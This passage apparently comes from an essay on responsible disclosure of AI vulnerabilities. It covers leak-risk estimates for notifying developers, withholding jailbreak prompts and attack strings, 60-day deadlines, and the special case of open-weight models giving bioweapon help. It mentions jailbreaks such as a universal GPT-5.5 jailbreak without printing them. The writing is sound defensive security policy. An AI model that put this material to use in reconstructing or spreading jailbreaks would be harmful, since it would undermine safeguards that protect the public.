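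Telling every affected developer protects more users but increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a chance *q* of leaking the flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30. A finder can reduce the risk by testing which models have the flaw and starting with developers that can act on the report. Sending the report to a long list of developers makes sense only if the flaw is widespread or would do little harm if it leaked.

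Publishing only the class of flaw works well for many behavioural problems. It is riskier for jailbreaks, since a rough hint was enough for an expert with AI agents to reconstruct the OCaml flaw. A jailbreak's description should therefore focus on which models failed and how serious the result was, and include little about how the finder worded the request. *Policy Pulse* reported that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, but did not print the prompt.

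Holding back some examples, even from the developer, also lets the finder test later whether a fix covers the broader problem. Transluce may withhold some attack strings for this reason. With KataGo, a test that used only the original ring positions would have made the defence look complete.

Publishing in stages needs an end date that does not depend on a perfect fix. Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after notifying the developer, unless both agree to extend the period and the developer is making a good-faith effort. That gives a company that runs its model on its own servers time to train a new filter, as Anthropic did in less than three weeks. The waiting period helps much less when the model's weights have been released, because most of the vulnerable copies may still be in use when it ends.

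A staged release can also fail because outsiders reproduce what was withheld. While OpenAI was holding back the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same. A finder who expects others to reproduce a jailbreak within weeks gains little by waiting several months to disclose it, but a short wait may still help a lot if the developer uses the time to work on a fix.

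Withholding a prompt is easiest to defend when it gets a model with released weights to give serious help with biological weapons. Publishing it would help attackers immediately, and the developer couldn't update every copy of the model. The finder can still tell the developer, which can train the next version to resist the attack and consider the weakness when deciding whether to release more weights.
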